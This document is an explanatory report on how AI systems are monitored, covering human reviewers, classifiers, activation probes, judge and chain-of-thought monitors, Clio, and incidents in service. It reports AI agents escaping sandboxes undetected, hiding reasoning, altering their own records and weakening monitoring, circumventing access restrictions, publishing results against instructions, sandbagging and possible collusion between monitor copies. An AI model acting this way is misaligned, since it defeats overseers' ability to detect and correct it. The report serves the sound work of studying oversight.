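*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 420 people on a wider range of questions, with less encouraging results. The small model GPT-5-mini scored 68.9% and people scored 49.9%. Combining their answers gave 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model gave alone. Combining answers works well only if people are right where the AI is wrong and there is some way to identify those questions. People had the better answer on only 8.9% of the questions, and the AI's confidence did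 little to identify which ones.

On the questions where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. Splitting questions into smaller parts added 25 percentage points on a reading test but nothing on three tests of spotting deception, the closest of these tasks to what a monitoring team does.

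### What positive reactions can measure

A model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reports that more than 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive, which is good evidence that they find it useful.

The score is much weaker evidence that the reviewer catches most errors, because developers can react only to the comments the reviewer posts. It is closer to precision than to recall. Limiting the reviewer to high-confidence comments can raise the score, but it lets more bugs through.

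The reactions can also be wrong. Trębacz several times thought a comment was mistaken, then found after an hour's work that the model was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to assess comments struggled to judge them on code they did not maintain. Planted bugs, like those used to test CriticGPT, would be a better measure because the right answer is known in advance. OpenAI also tracks how many comments lead to a change in the code and how many issues remain unaddressed.

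Trębacz warns that some developers have started to treat the model's approval as proof that code is safe. The same model writes much of the code and reviews it, so it may overlook the same problems in both roles. A developer who stops checking the code removes the only other reader who might notice them.

### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Many rules and company policies call for a *human in the loop*, a person who approves an AI system's actions or can override them. Having such a person is not a safeguard in itself. In Anthropic's experiment, a person had the chance to stop every dangerous command, and about 86% still got through.

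Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue that some organisations include a person only as a formality, in a system never designed to take that person's judgement into account. They accept that a human in the loop can work, but want the system's builders to show that it does. The person must understand the system well enough to detect a failure, and must have time to act before harm occurs.

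The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including overseers who remain aware of automation bias. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why compliance is hard to test. An auditor could use a checklist that asks whether the overseer has been trained and whether there is a stop button. A checklist is easy to apply, but it doesn't show whether overseers will intervene when they should. The Claude Code testers, for example, could refuse any command but mostly didn't. The auditor could instead run an experiment that counts how many known errors overseers catch. This tests oversight directly, but it needs specialist staff, and the results may not apply to another workplace or after a software update. Langer and colleagues suggest using experiments where a checklist gives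 no clear answer. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant.

Some financial regulators also doubt the value of keeping a human in the loop. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, considered it more important to retain overall accountability. A bank can hold a named manager responsible for an AI system's performance without having anyone approve each of its decisions.

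Reviewing AI's work may also erode the skill needed to review it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI and may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of automation and from early studies of AI use. The fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiments got better with practice, though many of them were still making the judgments themselves. Reviewers might preserve the skill by regularly working without the assistant, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating staff and training them to notice fatigue.

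Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved because an AI rater might try to sabotage the process, and because people's values change, so a model has to ask them what they want in a new situation. Manheim and Homewood add that the law sometimes requires a human to be accountable. These are strong reasons to have people write the policies, decide unclear cases and answer for the results, but much weaker reasons to have someone approve hundreds of routine actions a day. A team that handles fewer cases can also give each one more time.

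### Laboratory sessions and months of work

None of these experiments followed paid reviewers of AI interactions over months of work. Working reviewers should do better than the volunteers because they have written policies, training and colleagues to consult, though they may also have quotas and daily exposure to distressing material, which could make them worse. The Claude Code testers became less careful within a single session, but the experiment could not show whether they would recover by the next morning or grow less careful from day to day.

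Real cases will also be far rarer in some monitoring queues than in these experiments. Most studies of rare targets used frequencies of 2% to 5%, and few went below 1%, so the same pattern may not hold at lower frequencies.

A company could study this directly by adding known harmful cases to its reviewers' queues for a year and comparing how many each person catches in the first month and the twelfth. It would have to add only a few, because each planted case makes harm less rare in the queue and could keep reviewers more alert than usual.

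## How automated monitors work and how they score in tests

Four main types of monitors select cases for human reviewers. They differ in their inputs and in how much computing they need.

### Text classifiers

A text classifier scores how likely a conversation is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service blocks the reply or sends the conversation for further review.

Developers usually build an automated monitor by further training a small language model on examples of harmful and harmless conversations. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect Claude against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safety training. Anthropic used a "constitution", a set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, to generate artificial conversations for training.

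The developer then chooses the threshold. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more harm but refuses more harmless requests. Anthropic's researchers set theirs so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the real chatbot conversations in WildChat, a public dataset.

A text classifier processes every token it screens, so the computation it needs depends mainly on its size. A small classifier adds little computation, but it may also interpret the text less accurately.

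### Activation classifiers

As a language model processes each token, every layer of the model computes thousands of numbers, its *activations*. An activation classifier, or *probe*, reads these numbers instead of the text. The simplest kind multiplies each activation *x* by a learned weight *w* and adds up the results, along with a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

A standard function turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until harmful examples score high and harmless ones low.

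Probes need very little computation because the model has already computed the activations to write its reply. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single token can score high by chance, so the monitor smooths the scores. One method averages each new score with the previous average. If the threshold is 5 and three tokens score 0, 8 and 0, the running averages are 0, 4 and 2, and the monitor doesn't flag the conversation. If the tokens score 0, 8 and 8, the average reaches 6 and the monitor flags it.

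In a probe's training data, the label "harmful" applies to a whole conversation, but the probe has to score each token as it appears. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score even a friendly greeting as harmful when it opens a harmful conversation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to tokens that the probe already scored as harmful, so it could score the greeting as harmless without penalty.

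A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so each new model needs a new probe. A business that rents a model through a cloud provider normally can't use probes, because only the organisation running the model can see its activations.

### Language models as judges

A developer can also have a language model act as the monitor by giving it the transcript and instructions describing what to look for, then asking for a verdict. The model needs no special training for this, so the developer can change the policy just by rewriting the instructions. The model can also follow a long sequence of actions and explain what looks wrong.

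A judge model is usually the most expensive type of monitor. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind note in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a judge as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost of running the service.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested judge models by giving agents a side task in addition to their main one. The judge reviewed each agent's actions and tried to detect the side task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) shows that detection depended on the relative strength of the judge and the agent. That could become a problem for a developer's newest model, because there may be no stronger model available to judge it.

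### Monitors that read the chain of thought

When a coding agent edits a test file and its program then passes every test, a monitor that sees only actions will detect the edit but may not be able to distinguish repairing a faulty test from cheating. The agent's chain of thought might show which it did, for example if it contains a plan to delete a test that the program keeps failing.

A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that receives an agent's reasoning, usually along with its actions, and judges what the agent was doing. The reasoning can run to tens of thousands of words, and each word adds to the cost of monitoring.

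OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's chain of thought to be informative. Training rewards models for their final answers, so it favours reasoning that helps to reach them, and it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning, so they have less reason to leave things out. For the same reason, OpenAI tries to avoid training directly on the chain of thought, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Punishing suspicious reasoning might only teach a model to stop writing it down.

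### OpenAI's staged system

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes how several of these types can work together.

1. Activation classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. If they detect a possible problem, automated investigators examine the agent's actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The investigators become more sophisticated, and use more computing, as a case moves up.
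3. The system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. A likely breach of a critical security boundary gets the highest priority, and the safety, security and research teams are paged.
4. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step makes a pause the default, so a team that cannot decide must stop the work. An hour could still pass between the first concern and the pause, and the 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem produced about 1.5 billion tokens an hour.

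OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model uses tools in an evaluation or in *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. For the more powerful Astra, it requires monitoring of all tool use. OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover some runs with tools. The new system adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the runs it monitors. OpenAI's announcement contains no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how many real breaches each stage would miss.

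### Anthropic's classifiers in tests

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude. It also increased the computation Claude needed by 23.7%.

Cunningham and colleagues then replaced separate classifiers for prompts and replies with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each reply together with the prompt. Next, they put a text classifier that needs less compute in front of it to screen all traffic. Finally, they replaced this first classifier with a probe.

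For a month from December 2025, the final system ran on real traffic with blocking turned off. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the text classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving slightly more weight to the probe, and flagged about 50.

The two stages complement each other because a probe and a text classifier are less likely to make the same errors than two text classifiers are. The probe also did well alone. About 1.4% of about 7,000 attempts to obtain harmful information succeeded against its best version, though that version flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

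To test the full systems, Anthropic paid people to look for a single method that would make the model answer eight forbidden questions about weapons. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk weakness if it worked on more than five of the questions and produced at least half as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing, compared with the old system | High-risk weaknesses found | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
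|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system, with separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the old system still added 23.7% to the computing Claude uses, the final one would add only about 0.8%.

The improvement in security is less certain, because the testers found few weaknesses. If the final system were only as secure as the version with two text classifiers, they would still have found at most one weakness about 48% of the time. If it were only as secure as the old system, they would have done so about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and payments between some tests. No method found in the final test worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid programme had found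 such methods for the version with two text classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt copy of the old system refused. They compare it with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the fall look much larger, at almost nine-tenths. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

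### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, a harder problem than detecting weapons questions. These requests closely resemble the ordinary work of people who defend computer systems. They compared probes with Gemini models prompted to judge the same requests.

| Monitor | Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | Legitimate security questions wrongly flagged | Short attack requests missed |
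|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% |
| Simple averaging probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% |

The selected probe missed the same share of these attacks as Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many ordinary requests. A false positive rate of 0.7% would produce about seven million false flags from a billion harmless interactions. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this when they set the probe's threshold, by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

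Pro, the larger and more expensive of the two judges, missed almost twice as many attacks as Flash but raised fewer false alarms. Developers can adjust a probe's threshold to trade one kind of error for the other, but they can't do this with a judge that answers only yes or no. The researchers tried eight other sets of instructions, and none was significantly better.

Combining the two types of monitor gave the best results. The probe classified the requests it scored as clearly high or low and passed the rest to a Gemini judge. When Gemini Flash judged about 8% of the requests, the combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, though the uncertainty was large. A cheaper setting cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and still did better. Google has since deployed probes in Gemini products.

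### How well monitors can read reasoning

OpenAI's December 2025 study of chain-of-thought monitoring used 13 evaluations in 24 test environments. Some evaluations change one thing, such as adding a hint to an exam question, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a certain theorem, and test whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. A third group covers conduct that testers can measure independently, such as cheating on a programming task.

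OpenAI scores the monitors with *g-mean²*, which is recall multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores zero. The measure does not account for how rare misconduct is, so the hypothetical monitor that screened a billion interactions would score 0.949 out of 1, although more than 99% of its flags were false.

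In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and more capable monitors generally did better. However, monitors did very poorly on one test, in which they had to detect whether a model was reasoning about how to please the user.

A small model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one while being easier to monitor. This takes more computing power and may slightly reduce capability, a tradeoff that OpenAI calls a *monitorability tax*. Researchers also gave monitors more useful information by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". The reasoning the model wrote before answering was more helpful than the answer itself.

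METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the share of side tasks that agents complete without the monitor detecting them. It compares monitors that have access to the agent's reasoning with monitors that do not.

Measuring a change over time is harder. One of OpenAI's evaluations tests for *sandbagging* (deliberately performing badly), and its scores appeared to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues traced the fall to chance. The evaluation asks each question 30 times with a hint toward a wrong answer and 30 times without. If the hint does nothing, random variation still makes it look effective on about half of the questions, and a monitor can't find evidence of sandbagging on those questions because none took place.

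The researchers now use some runs to select questions where the hint has a clear effect, and the rest to score the monitor. Late in training, fewer than 10% of questions passed that selection, too few for a reliable score. The apparent fall in monitorability was therefore an error, but the evaluation can't show that monitorability held up.

### Signs that models are becoming harder to monitor

In late 2025, the evidence on chain-of-thought monitorability was mostly encouraging. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether the text contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models did well on both. OpenAI had also found no meaningful decline in monitorability across two large training runs. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains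 of thought, and that's good*, OpenAI later described this limited control as reassuring because it makes it hard for a model to keep things out of its reasoning text.

UK AISI warned in May 2026 that these advantages might not last. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and other organisations. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. They considered the chain of thought the most informative signal for monitors. Watching actions provides a minimum level of oversight and works best when a harmful action is obvious.

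The same report judged that existing techniques largely worked well on the models of the time. Its lead author, Jordan Taylor, wrote in a personal comment that models deliberately doing bad things could usually be caught. The concern was that this depended on features developers might not preserve, such as reasoning in readable text.

UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several such features were weakening by December. The Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 described the main results in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

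Models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without showing any working. The models UK AISI had tested previously could only do this for problems of up to about six minutes. A chain-of-thought monitor may have little to read on tasks that models can solve this way.

Newer models were also better at omitting specified content from their reasoning when researchers told them to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The test did not measure how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

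For the third result, researchers had models try to leave a *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach, while monitors saw only the models' actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The newest model tested, code-named DERWENT, reached 32%.

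Those figures leave out refusals. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The researchers also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the cases that required the most complicated actions, which suggests that monitoring actions still works well against misconduct that takes many steps.

Developers have reported similar findings about their own models. Guan and colleagues had promised that OpenAI would publish monitorability results in its future *system cards*, the documents that developers release with new models. OpenAI later reported a marked fall for GPT-6 Astra, and Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, according to 凤凰网科技. Some of OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal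 work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any model had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

OpenAI says Astra's shorter reasoning was unintentional. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects AI models' reasoning to become harder to monitor over time, as Axios reported in *AI models are becoming unknowable*.

### What the experts disagree about

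The experts interviewed for *Loss of Oversight* disagreed about how much of this matters and what could replace the weakening methods. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises several of the disputes.

Some of the disagreement concerns *latent reasoning*, in which a model works through a problem entirely in its internal state. If such designs replaced models that reason in text, monitors would lose one of their best sources of evidence. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, warns that these designs could very quickly make reasoning and communication between agents much harder to monitor. It wants companies to publish regular, externally verified information about how much latent reasoning their designs allow. Astra's results on mathematics suggest monitors could also lose this evidence gradually, as ordinary models come to need less written reasoning.

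Experts also differ on whether monitoring and controlling a model's actions would be enough without readable reasoning. A developer can block a suspicious action, undo it or have the model try again without knowing why the model acted. This should work best when the harm is obvious and takes many steps. The sandbox results partly support both sides, since the monitor caught almost all the complicated escapes but missed many simpler ones. If these measures are not enough, developers will need stronger evidence before release that the model itself can be trusted.

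That evidence often comes from *honeypots*, artificial situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. Experts disagree about what a good result proves. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of its runs whether it was being evaluated. A model might behave well because it suspects a test, but this suspicion does not show that it would otherwise have behaved badly.

Another proposal is to train models to be honest about what they are doing. Many of the experts thought this could eventually become a central part of oversight, but they disagreed about whether the honesty would carry over from training to real use. For example, a model that has learned to admit mistakes when a grader asks may not mention them to a customer unprompted.

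Developers could also rely more on monitoring a model's internal activity. *Loss of Oversight* calls this a promising backstop, noting that simple probes are already in service but more advanced techniques are still too immature for broad use. Anthropic's interpretability team gave a similar assessment in its December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

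### Why test scores may not carry over to real use

False positive rates are easier to trust than recall figures, because developers have plenty of harmless traffic to test on. Anthropic could run its new classifiers on a month of real requests and count the flags, but that count does not measure recall.

To measure a monitor's recall, the share of harmful cases it catches, a developer needs known harmful examples, and real ones are scarce. If a monitor catches 18 of 20 known cases, its measured recall is 90%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%. Known cases are also a biased sample. Many are known only because a monitor flagged them, so a similar monitor will tend to do well on them.

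Developers fill the gap with invented cases from experts, language models and paid testers. A monitor's measured miss rate depends strongly on how these cases are made. The probe Google DeepMind selected missed 2.4% of the attacks in one test set and 42.5% in another. A single recall figure therefore means little unless the developer also explains what was in the test.

Users and their requests change too. Kramár and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different kinds of traffic, and some designs performed badly. One wrongly flagged about 1% of short harmless requests but 82% of very long ones, which were missing from its training data. A developer that had tested it only on short requests would have discovered the problem when customers began uploading large codebases. Training another design on long inputs mostly solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

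OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网科技. Tests on agents that don't know about the monitor could therefore overstate how well it works on deployed agents, which may know about it.

As a model misbehaves less often in tests, researchers collect fewer examples of misconduct, so the monitor's score becomes less certain. OpenAI can still test whether monitors correctly interpret a model's reasoning on harmless tasks, but it does not know how well those results predict whether monitors will detect real misconduct.

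## What monitors in service have caught and missed

Monitors in service process traffic that no test set fully reproduces, and developers have published some of what these monitors found. Some of this evidence comes from running records covering thousands or millions of interactions. The rest comes from single incidents, including some in which a monitor raised a correct alarm but people did not prevent the harm.

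### How Clio works

Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations, looks for patterns across many of them. Analysts don't have to decide beforehand what to look for, so they can find kinds of misuse that nobody foresaw. Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio's five steps.

1. A model extracts *facets* from each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of turns.
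2. Clio converts one of these descriptions into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts the conversations into clusters. It places a chosen number of centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats until the clusters settle.
3. A model reads sample conversations from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.
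4. Clio groups the clusters into broader categories, so that thousands of narrow topics fit under a few dozen headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, where they can colour the clusters by size, growth or other attributes.

Suppose forty accounts each ask a model to write a polite letter from a bank. Any one of these requests could come from a bank employee, so a classifier would probably let it through. Clio would tend to put all forty conversations in the same cluster, where an analyst might notice that the requests were nearly identical.

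Four layers protect users' privacy. The model that summarises each conversation has instructions to leave out private details. Clio then discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The model that writes the cluster summaries has the same instructions as the first, and a final model removes any cluster whose summary still contains private details. Anthropic counts information as private even if it identifies only a small group, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

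Tamkin and colleagues tested these layers on 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the clusters that analysts would see. The layers do not provide a mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is hard to give for a system that writes free text.

For safety work, Anthropic drops two of the four layers of protection, the minimum cluster size and the final check. Investigators may be looking for a handful of accounts, which the minimum size would hide. They can also trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic limits access to a small number of authorised staff and does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster. But the reassuring result from 5,000 conversations comes from using all four layers, and users under investigation get only two.

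### What Clio found

To check whether Clio describes traffic correctly, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio identifies common topics accurately, but weaker evidence about misuse, because people who break the rules may disguise what they want, and no one had a reason to do that in the artificial conversations.

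Clio has also led to enforcement. In September 2024 it revealed a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Other clusters led staff to accounts that shared one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and to accounts reselling access to Claude.

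Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic staff ran Clio on conversations about American politics. They found many harmless uses, such as explanations of the political system, and some clusters that needed a closer look. Most of the election-related activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, which Anthropic's rules forbid, including writing campaign material.

Anthropic also used Clio to check its existing safety classifiers. A Claude model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Agreement on individual conversations was probably lower, because averages hide disagreements about single cases.

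The clusters where the two measures disagreed were the most useful. The classifiers often flagged people asking for help with their résumés, perhaps because a résumé is full of personal details and the rules forbid tracking individuals. They also flagged harmless programming questions related to security, and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing how much damage a sword does. But they missed some sexually explicit material, flagging only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing novels with extreme sexual and violent content.

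These comparisons treat the Claude model's ratings as correct. If the model and the classifiers made the same mistake, their scores would agree and the comparison would not reveal it.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse and cannot prove that a pattern is absent. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so one request for help with an attack could be grouped with hundreds of less serious conversations under a title that describes the majority. Clio therefore complements monitors that judge conversations one at a time.

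### Labels that nobody can check against the conversation

In spring 2026, Anthropic let researchers from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR use the system for their own studies. Anthropic renamed it Anthropic Insights that August. Each group analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the system returned categories and percentages without showing the researchers any of the conversations.

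Nobody could read individual conversations, which protected users but made errors hard to catch, such as when a badly worded question put conversations in misleading categories. Anthropic's own staff rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that because every new dataset needed a privacy review, so they practised on the public WildChat conversations, which they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

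METR had Claude estimate how long programming tasks would take without AI, and partially checked this method by comparing such estimates with times that developers had recorded in an earlier study. The two were correlated. A safety team could similarly test its questions on conversations whose users had agreed to let people read them, though those users would probably include few criminals.

Microsoft faces a related problem with the system it uses to label Bing chats, which tracks how people use the service and does not flag misconduct. When engineers switch the system to a new model, the mix of labels can change even if users behave the same way. The engineers run the new model on a small sample, compare the results with a known baseline and adjust the instructions if necessary. They also recognise that a change may mean the new model is more accurate.

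If flags for fraud double in the week a developer upgrades its harm monitor, fraud may have increased, or the new monitor may simply flag more of it. Running the old and new monitors on the same traffic for a while would show how much of the increase comes from the upgrade, but the developer would have to pay for both.

### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reviews the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some of the company's internal systems and read the code behind its safeguards, so their misconduct could do more damage than misconduct in an ordinary chat.

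The monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, received everything an agent had read, written and done, including its chain of thought. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), it reviewed each run within 30 minutes of its end, assigned it a category and a severity level, and alerted staff to suspicious cases. It covered more than 99.9% of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local setups.

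Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of those came from staff testing the system. No real run triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims.

An average of about seven moderate alerts a day is few enough for people to investigate properly. In one case, an agent encountered an access restriction and tried several ways around it before complying. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this, so it rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

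The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. Since the monitor read nearly everything, the uncertainty comes from its recall, which OpenAI could not confidently measure on real traffic. If the monitor had an independent 50% chance of catching each case of scheming, it would miss all of four cases only one time in 16, so a clean record would make a large number of cases unlikely. But the chances would not be independent if the monitor could not recognise one kind of scheming, and it could then miss any number of cases of that kind.

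OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported through other channels, as well as some they had not reported. If employees had reported 30 cases, for example, catching all of them would suggest a recall of at least 90% for similar cases. But people tend to report what is easy to notice, and those cases are probably easy for a monitor to detect too. In a separate test, the monitor got a perfect score on agents that tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI acknowledged that this test was easier than real use in several ways.

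### A model judging its own kind

When OpenAI presented this monitor, a critic objected that the company was using its latest model to monitor copies of itself. If that model began to scheme, it might also decide not to report other copies doing the same.

The monitor's author accepted that collusion was a concern and that OpenAI needed to watch for it and measure it. But he thought that using the most powerful models as monitors was, on balance, the right choice for now. OpenAI also had different monitors, including older models, review each run. The misconduct it had seen so far came mostly from agents too determined to complete their task, or to appear to have completed it, and such an agent would have little reason to protect another one.

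Using several models as monitors is sensible because an older model is less likely to share a new model's aims. But an older model may also be less able to understand what the new one is doing, and it could still share some of its blind spots. The argument that past misconduct shows agents are merely overeager is weaker, because the evidence for it comes largely from the monitors whose reliability is in question. Independent checks, such as planted cases and human review of unflagged runs, would help more.

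### Problems that appeared only in use

Monitored use can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI gave a limited group of staff access to a different model, which it had built to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model did things its tests before deployment had not detected. In one internal evaluation, it published a result on a public website after being told to post it only on the company's internal chat service.

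OpenAI withdrew the publication quickly, but others had already seen it and used the method in their own work. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and prompt the user to review it.

Engineers then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. The replays were a useful but limited test, because the model did not always repeat its earlier misconduct and the engineers had designed the safeguards with that misconduct in mind. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

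### Influence campaigns and espionage

In October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns (The Record, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026). The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names.

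By the time of the bans, some of the Russian claims had spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators' social media comments seem to have attracted little attention. Chat records alone could not have shown this difference in reach. Bans can stop an operator from producing more material with those accounts, but they do not remove material already in circulation.

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity that it later attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

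Anthropic staff spent ten days working out how far the operation extended, banning accounts as they identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities, according to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). They used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved. An attack that runs mostly on AI can proceed much faster than a ten-day investigation. Detection stopped the group from continuing with those accounts, but it came too late for the organisations already breached.

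### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a local school, and then took her own life. OpenAI has confirmed that it had found her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, in June 2025. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that automated tools and human investigators identified the account as being used in support of violence. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence.

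OpenAI banned the account. It also considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral, according to Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The shooter kept using ChatGPT through other accounts, according to CIPPIC. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

In this case, the monitor worked and a person looked at the result. Any failure was in the decision that followed and in the later accounts. Banning someone removes one source of help with an attack but does not address their intentions. It may also end the record that would have shown them becoming more serious, unless the company recognises them under a new account.

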